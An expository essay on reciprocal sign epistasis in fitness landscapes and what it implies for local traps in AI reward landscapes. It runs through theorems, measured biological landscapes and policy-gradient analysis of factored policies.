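# Reciprocal sign epistasis as a model of how reward landscapes trap training

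## Landscapes, epistasis and the analogy with training

Two genetic mutations show reciprocal sign epistasis when each is harmful or useful depending on whether the organism carries the other. Typically, each mutation weakens the organism on its own, but the two together strengthen it. Such pairs matter to evolutionary biologists because natural selection tends to keep changes that help immediately, and neither of these does. Training an AI model also proceeds by many small changes that improve a score, so the same obstacle could arise there. Researchers disagree about how often it does.

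### Wright's landscape

The geneticist Sewall Wright presented the idea of a fitness landscape at a genetics congress in 1932. A fitness landscape is a set of variants, a rule for which variants are one step apart, and a fitness value for each variant. Wright's variants were genotypes, the full combinations of gene versions that an organism can carry. One step replaced a single gene version, and fitness meant, roughly, success at leaving offspring. *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) identifies this structure in the first diagram of the 1932 paper, which shows 32 combinations, each one step from five others and two steps from ten. In general, L genes with two versions each give 2^L genotypes, which sit at the corners of an L-dimensional cube (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*).

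Wright estimated that drawing that cube for a real organism would take thousands of dimensions, which is impossible. He drew a flat contour map with hills and hollows instead, partly because his mentor feared that biologists would not follow the mathematics. On such a landscape, he wrote, "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", while higher peaks may lie beyond valleys. A local peak is a variant that no single allowed step improves. A fitness valley consists of the worse intermediates between two better variants, and a landscape is rugged if it has more than one local peak.

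The map has caused much confusion. Contour lines need a continuous surface, but genotypes are separate points with no natural arrangement on a flat page, and Pigliucci regards the metaphor as deeply flawed. Skipper and Dietrich (2012), in *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape*, defend it as a rough guide to thought, but they too describe two incompatible readings of the drawing. In one, each point is a genotype with its own fitness. In the other, each point is a whole population, located by how common each gene version is, and the height is the population's mean fitness. Both readings have a counterpart in AI training. The definitions of epistasis need only the genotype reading, and they can be applied without a drawing, from a list of variants, neighbours and heights.

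Weinreich, Watson and Chao (2005), in *Sign Epistasis and Genetic Constraint on Evolutionary Trajectories*, describe how a population moves on such a list using a standard simplification that biologists call strong selection and weak mutation. Every member of the population has the same genotype, so the population is a single point. Occasionally a mutation appears, and selection either spreads it to everyone or eliminates it before the next one arrives. The population's fitness therefore rises one beneficial mutation at a time and never falls.

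That is an idealisation. It holds only when Nu is far smaller than 1/log(Ns/2), where N is the population size, u the mutation rate and s the mutant's fitness advantage (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019, *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*). Many cancers violate this condition because they have large populations and high mutation rates. A cell with a harmful mutation can then acquire a second mutation before selection removes the first.

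### Magnitude, simple sign and reciprocal sign epistasis

Epistasis means that the effect of one change depends on whether another is present. Two changes give four combinations. Write r00 for the score with neither change, r10 and r01 for the scores with only the first or only the second, and r11 for the score with both. The first change is worth r10 − r00 without the second and r11 − r01 with it. The gap between those two numbers measures the epistasis:

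ε = r11 − r10 − r01 + r00

If the effects add up, ε is zero. If they do not, biologists classify the pair by the signs of the effects. *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* (Ribeca, Castro and colleagues, 2026) gives the current definitions. Under magnitude epistasis, the size of an effect varies but a useful change stays useful. Under simple sign epistasis, only one of the two changes switches between harmful and useful depending on the other. Under reciprocal sign epistasis, both switch.

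| Kind | Neither (r00) | First only (r10) | Second only (r01) | Both (r11) | First change, without / with the second | Second change, without / with the first | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | +1 / +4 | +1 / +4 | 3 |
| Simple sign | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | −1 / +2 | +1 / +4 | 3 |
| Reciprocal sign | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 / +2 | −1 / +2 | 3 |

All three squares have ε = 3, so ε measures the strength of an interaction and not its kind. The squares differ in the routes open to a climber. In the magnitude square, it can make the two changes in either order. In the simple sign square, it must make the second change first, but there is still a single peak, which can be reached from every starting point. The reciprocal square has two peaks, "neither" and "both". From "neither", either change alone loses a point, although the two together would gain one. Poelwijk, Tanase-Nicola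 and colleagues (2011), in *Reciprocal sign epistasis is a necessary condition for multi-peaked fitness landscapes*, proved that a landscape can have several peaks only if it contains a pair of changes that interact in this reciprocal way.

The reciprocal square, with scores 1, 0, 0 and 2, is easy to find in ordinary software. Suppose one part of a program writes lengths to a file and another part reads them and reports an answer. A grader gives 1 for a correct answer in miles, 2 for a correct answer in kilometres and 0 for a wrong answer. Both parts start in miles. Switching only the writer or only the reader to kilometres makes the answer wrong, which earns 0. Switching both earns 2.

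Streptomycin resistance in *E. coli* is a biological example. The mutations that confer it slow protein synthesis, which lowers fitness when the drug is absent. Other mutations compensate for this loss, but many of them were harmful in bacteria without the resistance. Weinreich and colleagues approximate this landscape by a square with two peaks, but note that the measurements cannot prove the peaks are isolated, because an untested mutation might open a way around the valley.

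Whether two changes are bad alone and good together, or good alone and bad together, can depend on which corner of the square is the starting point. When only the writer uses kilometres, the program scores 0. Switching the writer back to miles raises the score to 1, and switching the reader to kilometres instead raises it to 2. Making both changes leaves the writer in miles and the reader in kilometres, which scores 0 again. The two patterns are therefore the same phenomenon, with only the sign of ε changing, from 3 to −3.

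The kind of sign epistasis depends only on which scores are higher, so rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't affect it, but it can change ε. For example, scores of 1, 2, 2 and 4 have ε = 1, but their logarithms have ε = 0. A change can also be neutral, meaning it has no effect on the score. With scores of 1, 1, 1 and 2, neither change has an effect until the other is in place. This landscape has flat ground but no valley, and Ribeca and colleagues count squares with a neutral change as magnitude epistasis.

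### Gradients, rewards and policies

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, which measures errors, or to raise a reward, which measures success. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, then moves all the parameters a small step downhill. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Descending a loss is the same as climbing its negative, so the language of peaks applies to both losses and rewards.

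In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a reward. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses actions. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Policy gradient methods move the parameters in the direction that most raises the expected reward. To estimate that direction, they usually sample several attempts at a task, and the update makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. The reward landscape is the expected reward as a function of the model's parameters or of its choice probabilities.

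The program with the two units shows what the shape of such a landscape can be. Let a policy switch the writer to kilometres with probability p and, independently, the reader with probability q. This is a factored policy, one that makes several choices independently, each with its own probability. Its expected reward is

J = (1 − p)(1 − q) × 1 + pq × 2 = 1 − p − q + 3pq

The coefficient of pq is ε. The slope in p is 3q − 1 and the slope in q is 3p − 1. At p = q = 0 both slopes are −1, and since probabilities cannot fall below zero, that corner is a local peak, with an expected reward of 1. At p = q = 1/3 both slopes are zero. This point is a saddle, because J rises from it when p and q increase or decrease together and falls when one increases and the other decreases. A climber stops there only if it lands on the point exactly, though progress nearby is slow.

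A plateau is a region where the gradient is so small that progress nearly stops, even though the way up is open. Policies produce plateaus easily. Most models turn a list of adjustable scores, one per option, into probabilities through a formula called the softmax. Under gradient ascent, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives, the score of option i changes at the rate

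w_i (r_i − R)

where w_i is the option's probability, r_i its reward and R the average reward under the current policy. Options that beat the average rise. But an option that beats it by a full point, and that the policy picks once in a thousand attempts, rises at a rate of only 0.001.

### Two mappings from evolution to training

The analogy with evolution can run through a model's parameters or through its behaviours.

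| In evolution | Parameter mapping | Behaviour mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | One full setting of the parameters | One complete behaviour, such as a combination of choices |
| Mutation | A small change to the parameters | A switch in one choice |
| Fitness | Expected reward of the model with those parameters | Reward that the behaviour earns |
| Population | One model, a single point | The policy, with each behaviour's probability as its share |

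A theorem in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) supports the parameter mapping. It applies to a single network under a crude form of evolution, in which each step adds an independent random number to every parameter. The change is kept if the loss does not rise, and kept with probability e^(−βΔU) if the loss rises by ΔU, where β sets how strict the test is. As the random changes shrink, the network's path becomes that of gradient descent plus random noise, with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the changes. The noise cancels when averaged over many runs. If the test rejects every increase in loss, the average path still follows the gradient, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

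This scheme involves no population, so it resembles the biologists' model of a single point climbing by accepted mutations. But a biological mutation typically changes one site, while these changes adjust every parameter at once, and the equivalence is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small changes. Parameters are also continuous, so there is no ready-made list of mutations to pair up. One has to choose two changes, u and v, and score the model with neither, with each alone and with both. For small changes, ε is then approximately u^T H v, the curvature that links the two directions, where H is the landscape's matrix of second derivatives. The kind of epistasis also depends on the step size. Two directions that both slope upward show no sign epistasis for small enough steps, but may show it for large ones.

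Under the behaviour mapping, variety already exists because a softmax policy gives every behaviour some probability. Training shifts these probabilities much as selection shifts the shares of variants in a mixed population, which *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the population-policy equivalence. In biology, the replicator equation describes such shifts, with each variant's share growing at the rate w_i (r_i − R). The same expression gave the change in an option's score, rather than its share, in the softmax example. Ordinary policy gradient therefore only resembles the replicator equation, while the natural gradient, which measures a step by how far it shifts the probabilities, reproduces it. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) obtains the same result by dropping the factor w_i from the change in scores. For an option with a probability of one in a hundred,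 this makes the score move a hundred times faster.

Wright's second landscape belongs here too. Wright (1942), in *Statistical Genetics and Evolution*, treated a population's mean fitness W as a surface over gene frequencies and derived the change in the frequency q of one gene version per generation as

Δq = [q(1 − q) / 2W] × dW/dq

For a factored policy, natural gradient ascent changes each probability p at the rate p(1 − p) × dJ/dp, which is the same rule apart from the divisor 2W. Wright also assumed that versions of different genes combine at random, just as a factored policy makes its choices independently. Weinreich and colleagues point out that when genes do not combine at random and there is epistasis, gene frequencies alone no longer determine mean fitness. A language model can likewise make a later choice depend on an earlier one, and the separate probabilities p and q then do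 not determine its expected reward.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sorts claims of this kind into identities, exact reductions supported by a theorem, and analogies of form that can fail. In these terms, the behaviour mapping is exact for natural gradient training of a policy with a separate score for each behaviour. For a large network it is an analogy, because many behaviours share the same parameters and one update changes them all. The two mappings can therefore give different results for the same case. Two behaviours may have a valley between them even when the parameter settings that produce them do not, so it must be clear which landscape a claim about traps concerns.

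Some researchers expect training to get trapped, since rewards often depend on several choices being right together and a gradient can lead away from the better combination. Others expect this to happen rarely in large networks, because a point where all of the millions of directions lead down should be uncommon. The statistician R. A. Fisher made a similar argument to Wright in 1931; as Skipper and Dietrich recount, he held that more dimensions mean fewer stable peaks. A third group thinks the problem is slowness, because even on a semismooth landscape, one of yes-or-no choices with no reciprocal sign epistasis, the way up may be too long to finish. Nichol and colleagues note that the length of uphill paths on fitness landscapes can in theory grow exponentially with the number of genes.

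## What evolutionary biology has established about reciprocal sign epistasis

Biologists have a theorem about when a landscape can have several peaks, formulas for how often reciprocal pairs should occur, and a small number of landscapes measured variant by variant. The theorem is the most firmly established of these. The measurements are harder to interpret because some landscapes with hundreds of peaks are still easy to climb.

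### Why several peaks require a reciprocal pair

The theorem of Poelwijk and colleagues applies to landscapes of yes-or-no choices. Its proof is easiest to follow if no two variants have exactly the same fitness. Every route of single changes from one peak to another has a lowest point. For a given pair of peaks, the proof uses the route whose lowest point is highest.

On this route, variant a comes just before that lowest point, m, and variant b comes just after it. Both are higher than m, and each differs from m by one change. The three therefore belong to a square whose fourth corner, d, differs from m by both changes. If d were higher than m, the hiker could lose less height by walking from a to b through d, so the route through m would not be the best one. Hence d is lower than m. The square shows reciprocal sign epistasis because the opposite corners a and b are both higher than the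 other two, m and d.

Dawid, Kiviet and colleagues (2010), in *Multiple peaks and reciprocal sign epistasis in an empirically determined genotype-phenotype landscape*, studied a bacterial repressor, a protein that switches genes off, together with the DNA it binds. Their landscape had 19 peaks. Consistent with the proof, pairs of mutations with reciprocal sign epistasis sat at the lowest point of the best paths between two peaks.

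Two groups strengthened the theorem in 2022 by proving that a landscape with K peaks contains at least K − 1 reciprocal pairs. The same two changes are counted once for each setting of the other sites in which they show reciprocal sign epistasis. The proofs appear in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions* (Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova) and *Occurrences of Reciprocal Sign Epistasis in Single- and Multi-Peaked Theoretical Fitness Landscapes* (Riehl, Phillips and colleagues).

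If the whole landscape starts under water and the level falls, each peak first appears as an island. Two islands join at some variant m that has a higher neighbour on each of them. By the hiker's argument, m belongs to a reciprocal square. Merging K islands into one takes K − 1 joins, and each join needs a separate square.

The theorem can fail when neighbours have equal fitness. Suppose the score is 2 with none of three changes, 3 with all three and 1 with only one or two. This landscape has two peaks, but none of its squares is strictly reciprocal. From the lower peak, any first change lowers the score by a point and a second leaves it the same, whereas in a reciprocal pair the second would raise it. If anything breaks the ties, however slightly, the theorem applies again and at least one reciprocal pair appears. Rewards with only a few possible values, such as pass or fail, create many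 such ties.

### A third change can open a way round

A landscape can contain a reciprocal pair and still have a single peak, so the converse of the theorem is false. For example, the program in which one part writes lengths to a file and another part reads them could allow a third change, in which the file labels its units and the reader converts them when necessary. The grader would add half a point for the label and deduct a tenth of a point whenever the reader has to convert.

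| | Both in miles | Only the writer in kilometres | Only the reader in kilometres | Both in kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Label | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The first row is still the reciprocal square, but neither of its high corners is a peak any more, because adding the label improves both. A climber that starts with everything in miles can add the label (1.5), switch the reader (2.4) and then switch the writer (2.5), gaining at every step.

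This escape relies on a second interaction. Switching the reader alone loses a point without the label and gains 0.9 with it, while the label helps in either case, so the reader and the label show simple sign epistasis. Some interaction of this sort is unavoidable because, as Saona and colleagues recount, Kristina Crona and colleagues proved that a reciprocal pair guarantees several peaks if no other pair of sites shows sign epistasis. Checking that condition means examining every other pair in the landscape. Poelwijk and colleagues argue that no condition on local interactions alone can guarantee several peaks.

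Nor does a large number of reciprocal pairs guarantee anything. Riehl and colleagues start from the "egg box", a landscape in which every square is reciprocal and half of all variants are peaks. They add one more yes-or-no change that is an improvement everywhere and leads into a second landscape with a single peak. Now no variant in the egg box is a peak, since the extra change always helps. Built up in this way to n sites, the landscape has

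2^(n−3) × (n² − 5n + 8) − 1

reciprocal squares out of 2^(n−3) × (n² − n). That is 64% of all squares for 10 sites and 96% for 100 sites, with one peak in both cases. The construction is artificial, but it means that counting reciprocal pairs cannot by itself establish that a system has traps.

### How common reciprocal pairs are

The simplest benchmark is a landscape in which every variant has an independent random fitness. There, one third of all pairs of mutations show reciprocal sign epistasis, one third show simple sign epistasis and one third show neither. A pair is reciprocal when the two fittest of its four variants lie at opposite corners of the square they form. The second fittest is equally likely to be at any of the three corners not occupied by the fittest, and only one of those is opposite it, so the probability is one third.

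Real landscapes are less chaotic, since a change that helps in one variant usually helps in a similar one too. Ribeca and colleagues measure this regularity by γ, the correlation between the effect of a change and the effect of the same change after one other site has changed. Without epistasis γ is 1. In the fully random landscape it is 0, because the effect of a change in one variant tells nothing about its effect next door. For landscapes whose fitness values follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and in which no site has a special role, they derive the expected share of reciprocal pairs:

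(2/π) × arcsin((1 − γ)/2)

The share with simple sign epistasis is

1 − (2/π) × [arcsin(γ) + 2 arcsin((1 − γ)/2)]

These formulas give the following percentages.

| γ | Reciprocal sign | Simple sign | Magnitude or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 3.2% | 22.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.8 | 6.4% | 28.2% | 65.4% |
| 0.5 | 16.1% | 34.5% | 49.4% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

At γ = 0.9, simple sign epistasis is seven times as common as reciprocal sign epistasis, because a weak interaction can reverse a mutation's effect only if that effect is already small. Reciprocal sign epistasis requires both mutations in a pair to have such small effects, while simple sign epistasis requires only one.

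Measured landscapes behave similarly. Ribeca and colleagues examined all the complete sub-landscapes of three, four or five sites in a collection of published landscapes. Reciprocal pairs made up a small part of all sign epistasis when epistasis was weak, and were at most about as common as simple sign epistasis when it was strong. The averages followed the Gaussian formulas closely. These landscapes are small, though, and the analysis did not account for measurement error, which can flip the measured sign of a small effect.

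The pattern breaks down where parts have to match. RNA folds by pairing its bases. Changing one base in a pair breaks the pair, and a suitable change to the other can restore it. Ribeca and colleagues computed the folding stability of all 450,774 double mutants of a 317-base piece of viral RNA. Among randomly chosen sites, 18% of pairs showed reciprocal sign epistasis and 20% showed simple sign epistasis. In some of their models, where each site has only one or two strong partners, reciprocal sign epistasis is more common than simple sign epistasis.

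*Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications* (Zhang, Chen and Li, 2024) describes a similar case in two proteins, barnase and barstar, which bind partly through opposite charges where they touch. A mutation that reverses the charge on one side is harmful, but reversing both charges restores a stable complex. Poelwijk and colleagues expected reciprocal pairs to be pervasive in nature because they follow logically from molecules binding only specific partners. How common such pairs are in a given system therefore depends on how much of it consists of matching parts.

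Reciprocal sign epistasis can also arise when two changes together overshoot a target. Suppose each change raises a trait by one unit, and fitness is highest when the trait is exactly one unit above its starting value. Each change is then beneficial alone but harmful once the other is present, even though their effects on the trait simply add up. Srivastava and Payne (2022), in *On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes*, studied selection for an intermediate trait value in models and in 1,137 measured landscapes of how strongly proteins bind DNA. This selection tended to add peaks, but the local peaks were usually nearly as high as the highest one, so a population that got stuck on one lost little fitness.

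### What sets the number of peaks

A count of reciprocal pairs gives an upper limit on the number of peaks, and the true number can be far below it. Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, asked what determines the typical number. For the Gaussian landscapes described above, with L yes-or-no sites, they found that the expected number depends only on L and γ:

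2^L × ∫ φ(x) Φ(x √((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)))^L dx

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from it falls below z. With ten sites (1,024 variants), the formula gives about 3 peaks at γ = 0.9, 7 at γ = 0.8, 27 at γ = 0.5 and 93 at γ = 0.

The formula assumes that interactions are spread evenly over the sites. If they occur only within separate blocks of sites, the number of peaks rises somewhat, because every combination of block peaks is a peak of the whole landscape. If they involve only a few sites, the number falls sharply. Suppose 10 sites out of 100 interact completely at random and the other 90 have fixed effects. The 90 add no peaks, since each has one best setting, so the landscape has about 93 peaks. A landscape of 100 sites with the same γ, about 0.99, but evenly spread interactions would have more than 70,000, even though the share of reciprocal pairs is almost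 the same in both, roughly 0.3%.

Ghafari and colleagues also compared their formula with measured landscapes of three to five sites and found that the average number of peaks was close to the prediction. They caution that a model with interactions confined to blocks fits such small landscapes nearly as well, so the data support the link between γ and the number of peaks better than they support any particular arrangement of the interactions.

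### Landscapes that biologists have measured

Kvitek and Sherlock (2011), in *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations Causes a Rugged Fitness Landscape*, found a reciprocal pair that had shaped the course of an evolution experiment. They analysed a population of about two billion yeast cells that had evolved for 448 generations on scarce glucose, and sequenced five successful clones from different times. Three clones carried independent mutations that cut short the gene MTH1. The other two had extra copies of the genes HXT6 and HXT7, which make proteins that bring glucose into the cell. None of the five clones had both kinds of mutation, and neither did any of the 46 further clones they tested.

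The researchers then built the missing combination by crossing strains, and let it compete. Each single mutant beat the ancestor, but the double mutant lost to the ancestor and to both single mutants. They suspect that the double mutant makes too many glucose transporters, since each mutation increases their production. Among four other pairs of beneficial mutations, none showed reciprocal sign epistasis and only one showed simple sign epistasis.

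The extra transporter genes are the higher of the two peaks. In one part of the population, MTH1 mutants first spread and then gave way to cells with the extra copies. Those cells had evidently climbed the higher peak from the ancestor rather than crossing the valley. The population moved from the lower peak to the higher one, although no single lineage did, because it still contained cells without the MTH1 mutation. Kvitek and Sherlock note that they could not test the pair in combination with every other mutation, so there may be a path between the peaks that avoids the valley.

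Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) mapped a much larger landscape in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*. They edited nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim inhibits. Nine letters allow 4^9 = 262,144 combinations, and the team measured bacterial growth in the presence of the drug for 99.7% of them. Most combinations broke the enzyme, so the team analysed a connected network of 135,178 variants, made up of working variants and their immediate neighbours.

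This network had 514 peaks, of which only 74 were high. When Papkou and colleagues simulated evolution from random starting points, more than 75% of populations reached a high peak, so most did not get stuck on the low peaks as Wright had feared. A typical high peak could be reached by uphill routes from 69% of the network, and a typical low peak from only 28 variants. The shortest uphill route to a high peak averaged 6.65 steps, only slightly more than the 6.06 on a landscape without obstacles.

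Researchers dispute how far this result generalises. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes by Adaptive Walks*, repeated the simulation and got nearly the same figure, 76.4%. They then applied the same test to five other measured landscapes, again counting the top 14% of peaks as high. Across all six, the share of climbs that reached a high peak ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. The share was about 25% even on completely random landscapes, so a result above 14% is not surprising in itself.

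They also disagree about how rugged the enzyme's landscape is. Papkou and colleagues state that a maximally rugged landscape would have a similar number of peaks to the enzyme's. Li and Zhang shuffled the measured fitness values and got about 5,900 peaks, or about 1,490 when they shuffled only the values of working variants. By either count, the enzyme's landscape is well short of the maximum. When Li and Zhang increased the ruggedness of model landscapes with the same dimensions, the share of climbs that reached high peaks fell from 96.3% to 26.4%. On this reading, the enzyme's landscape is easy to climb largely because it is only mildly rugged, and easy climbing is not a general property of landscapes with many peaks.

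*The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* (Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner, 2024) describes a landscape at the rugged extreme. The protein TetR represses genes by binding to a short stretch of DNA. The team varied eight letters of that stretch and measured how strongly TetR repressed a fluorescent protein. Among 17,765 connected variants, they found 2,092 peaks, 58 of which repressed more strongly than the natural sequence. Of all mutation pairs, 30% showed reciprocal sign epistasis, close to the third expected in a fully random landscape. This compares with 4.5% for similar binding sites in organisms such as yeast and animals, and 8–22% for well-studied proteins.

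About 20% of simulated populations reached one of the 58 high peaks, which make up only 3% of all peaks. The rest got stuck below the natural sequence. The experiment measured repression, which is a proxy for fitness only under some conditions. It also covered just 27% of the possible sequences, so an average variant had data for about a third of its neighbours, and some apparent peaks may have a higher neighbour that nobody measured. Shuffling the values gave 2,721 peaks on average, only moderately more than the real 2,092. This comparison with chance is more reliable because the shuffled data have the same gaps.

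### How populations cross valleys

In all these simulations, every step raised fitness, as happens under selection in a large population with rare mutations. Real populations can reach a better peak in four other ways, each under different conditions.

One is genetic drift, the random change in how common a variant is. In a small population, luck can spread a harmful mutation to every member. A formula of the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives the probability of this for a single new mutation:

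(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here N is the population size, each individual has one copy of the gene, and s is the mutation's effect on fitness, negative if harmful. A mutation that lowers fitness by 1% takes over a population of 100 about once in 316 appearances, and a population of 1,000 about once in 24 billion. A population can therefore cross a valley by drift only when the population is small or the valley is very shallow, roughly when N times the fitness loss is not much above 1.

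Being small also has a disadvantage, since drift can carry a population off a good peak as easily as across a valley. Westmann and colleagues simulated populations of 100, 100,000 and 100 million individuals on the TetR landscape, and 20%, 25% and 20% of them, respectively, reached high peaks. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* reports that larger populations generally reached higher fitness early in adaptation in simulations on eight measured landscapes, although an intermediate size did best on two of them.

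Large populations can cross a fitness valley by the route already described for cancers, in which a second mutation arises before selection removes the first. If each mutation arises at rate u and reduces fitness by s on its own, about u/s of the population carries it when new mutations balance selection. Some carriers then acquire the other mutation, so a population of size N produces about 2Nu²/s double mutants per generation, counting both orders in which the mutations can arise.

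Because u is squared, this route is very sensitive to the mutation rate. In the yeast experiment, N was about 2 × 10⁹ and the mutation rate was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per DNA letter. If each of two letter changes reduced fitness by 10% on its own, the double mutant would arise about once in 100 million generations. RNA viruses copy themselves far less accurately. With a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵ and only ten million viruses, the same pair would arise about once in 50 generations, although most new double mutants would still die out by chance. Ribeca and colleagues suggest this as the likely reason RNA viruses evolve quickly even though RNA landscapes are full of reciprocal pairs.

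Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, can bring the two changes together when different individuals carry them. It also separates them again. A rare double mutant nearly always mates with an individual that has neither change, and some of the offspring then inherit only one of the two, which puts them in the valley. If this splitting affects a fraction r of the double mutant's lineage each generation, and the pair raises fitness by a fraction t, the pair spreads only when

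(1 + t)(1 − r) > 1

If a pair of mutations has a 10% advantage, the recombination rate r must be below about 9% for the pair to spread while rare. Genes on different chromosomes have r = 50%, so a rare pair of mutations in such genes would have to double fitness to spread. Recombination thus helps a population cross a valley when it is infrequent or the two genes lie close together, but frequent recombination keeps the population at the old peak.

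The remaining possibility is to go around the valley through changes at other sites, as the labelled file allowed. This requires a suitable third change, but not luck or a large population. On the TetR landscape, the climbs that reached high peaks took 6.2 steps on average, while the direct distance was 3.6. Such detours take time, and on some landscapes a great deal of it, even without reciprocal pairs. Some sideways steps may also be neutral. For example, if the grader gave no bonus for the label, adding it would not change the score by itself but would still make the detour possible.

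Experiments can miss these routes because they cover only a few sites. Saona and colleagues point out that two peaks that seem separate may lie on one ridge when an experiment includes more sites. This supports the idea that high-dimensional landscapes have few traps, but the mathematical results are mixed. According to Ghafari and colleagues, adding sites at a fixed γ always lowers the share of variants that are peaks, but may raise the number of peaks. In the fully random landscape, the share is 1/(L + 1). Going from 10 sites to 20 lowers it from 9% to under 5% and raises the number of peaks from 93 to about 50,000.

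## The case that reward landscapes contain real traps

The theorem about peaks and reciprocal pairs applies exactly to a factored policy, which makes several choices independently. For such a policy, every strict peak in the table of rewards is also a local peak of expected reward, and gradient training that starts close enough to a poor peak ends there. These results are proven, so the strength of the case depends on how often real policies make their choices independently.

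### Two independent choices

The expected reward for the program with the two units is J = 1 − p − q + 3pq, where p and q are the probabilities of switching the writer and the reader from miles to kilometres. The slopes are 3q − 1 in p and 3p − 1 in q.

When p and q start equal, the saddle at (1/3, 1/3) separates two outcomes. If they start below 1/3, both slopes are negative, so training lowers both probabilities. This makes the slopes steeper, and training continues until the program always uses miles and earns 1. If they start above 1/3, training raises both until the program always uses kilometres and earns 2.

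This happens because the policy switches just one part much more often than it switches both. At p = q = 0.01, every 10,000 attempts include, on average, one that switches both parts and 198 that switch exactly one. The 198 failures outweigh the single success in the policy gradient, so training makes switching rarer even though switching both parts gives the best outcome.

In any reciprocal square, the first change pays only if the policy makes the second with a probability above

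loss / (loss + gain)

where the loss is what the first change costs alone and the gain is what it adds once the second is in place. Here that is 1 / (1 + 2). If the policy makes the second change only 1% of the time, the gain must exceed 99 times the loss.

When p and q start at different values, the result also depends on the training method. Plain gradient ascent on the probabilities ends at the lower peak from every start with p + q below 2/3, which is 22% of all starts. The natural gradient, which multiplies the slopes by p(1 − p) and q(1 − q), ends there from 26% of starts. For example, from p = 0.05 and q = 0.7, plain gradient ascent reaches a reward of 2 and the natural gradient reaches only 1. The natural gradient raises p, the probability of a rare choice, more slowly than it lowers q, the probability of a common one.

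### Any number of choices

With n yes-or-no changes, let pᵢ be the probability of making change i. The expected reward averages the reward r(x) over all 2^n combinations x:

J = Σₓ r(x) × Πᵢ (pᵢ if x includes change i, otherwise 1 − pᵢ)

Each probability appears only to the first power, so J is linear in each one when the others are fixed. Its slope in pᵢ is the average effect of change i, with the other choices sampled from the current policy.

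At a corner, where every probability is 0 or 1, the policy always produces the same combination, and the slopes of J are the exact gains and losses in reward from single changes. If that combination is a strict peak, meaning that any one change lowers its reward, then J falls in every direction from the corner, so the corner is a local peak of J.

The region around such a peak from which training cannot escape has a guaranteed minimum size. Let g be the smallest loss from a single change at the peak, and D the largest gain from a single change anywhere. If each choice departs from the peak with a probability below

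g / [(n − 1)(g + D)]

then every slope points back towards the peak. For the two-unit program this gives 1/3 again. With 100 choices and the same g and D, it gives only 0.34%. The true region can be larger, but the guarantee covers only policies that already make nearly every choice the same way each time.

J has no other strict peaks, because it is linear in each pᵢ. If some pᵢ lies strictly between 0 and 1, moving it in one direction or the other raises J or leaves it unchanged. The strict peaks of expected reward therefore correspond one to one with the strict peaks of the reward table. If no neighbouring combinations have equal rewards, the biologists' theorems linking peaks to reciprocal pairs apply unchanged to factored policies.

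The ways around a valley also apply to reward landscapes. In the version of the program with labelled files, a policy that starts close to unlabelled miles first raises the probability of the label. Switching the reader lowers the reward by 1 without the label and raises it by 0.9 with it, so the switch increases expected reward once the label's probability passes 53%. The policy then climbs to the top without crossing a valley.

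A factored policy also has an advantage over a program that changes one part at a time, because it can start away from a corner. At p = q = 1/2, both slopes are +1/2, and training reaches the higher peak. A policy that already strongly favors one option for each part starts near a corner and loses this advantage.

### Strict equilibria attract gradient training

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. It is strict if every such change lowers that player's reward. If a separate player makes each choice and all players receive the same reward, a strict Nash equilibrium is a strict peak of the reward table.

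In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved that a team of learners, each following the gradient for its own choice, makes the same updates as a single learner training a factored policy. Experiments on teams are therefore also evidence about single factored policies. Peshkin and colleagues also proved that every strict Nash equilibrium is a local peak for gradient training of a factored policy.

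The second proof assumes that the equilibrium does not lie on the boundary of the parameter space, so it does not cover the corners of the reward table, which do. Peshkin and colleagues note that the outcome there depends on how the method keeps the probabilities within bounds. The slope argument above covers these corners for exact gradients. It also holds for the softmax, which only approaches probabilities of 0 and 1. The probability of a yes-or-no choice then changes in proportion to [p(1 − p)]² times the slope, so it still moves in the same direction but at a different speed.

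Real training estimates slopes from samples, and errors in those estimates can push a policy out of a trap, but they may not make escape likely. *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) proves that policy gradient started near a strict equilibrium in which no player randomises converges to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1, if the steps are small enough. This holds even when the players estimate their gradients only from the rewards they receive. The proof covers policies with a separate probability for each action in each situation. Giannou and colleagues leave neural networks and the softmax as open questions.

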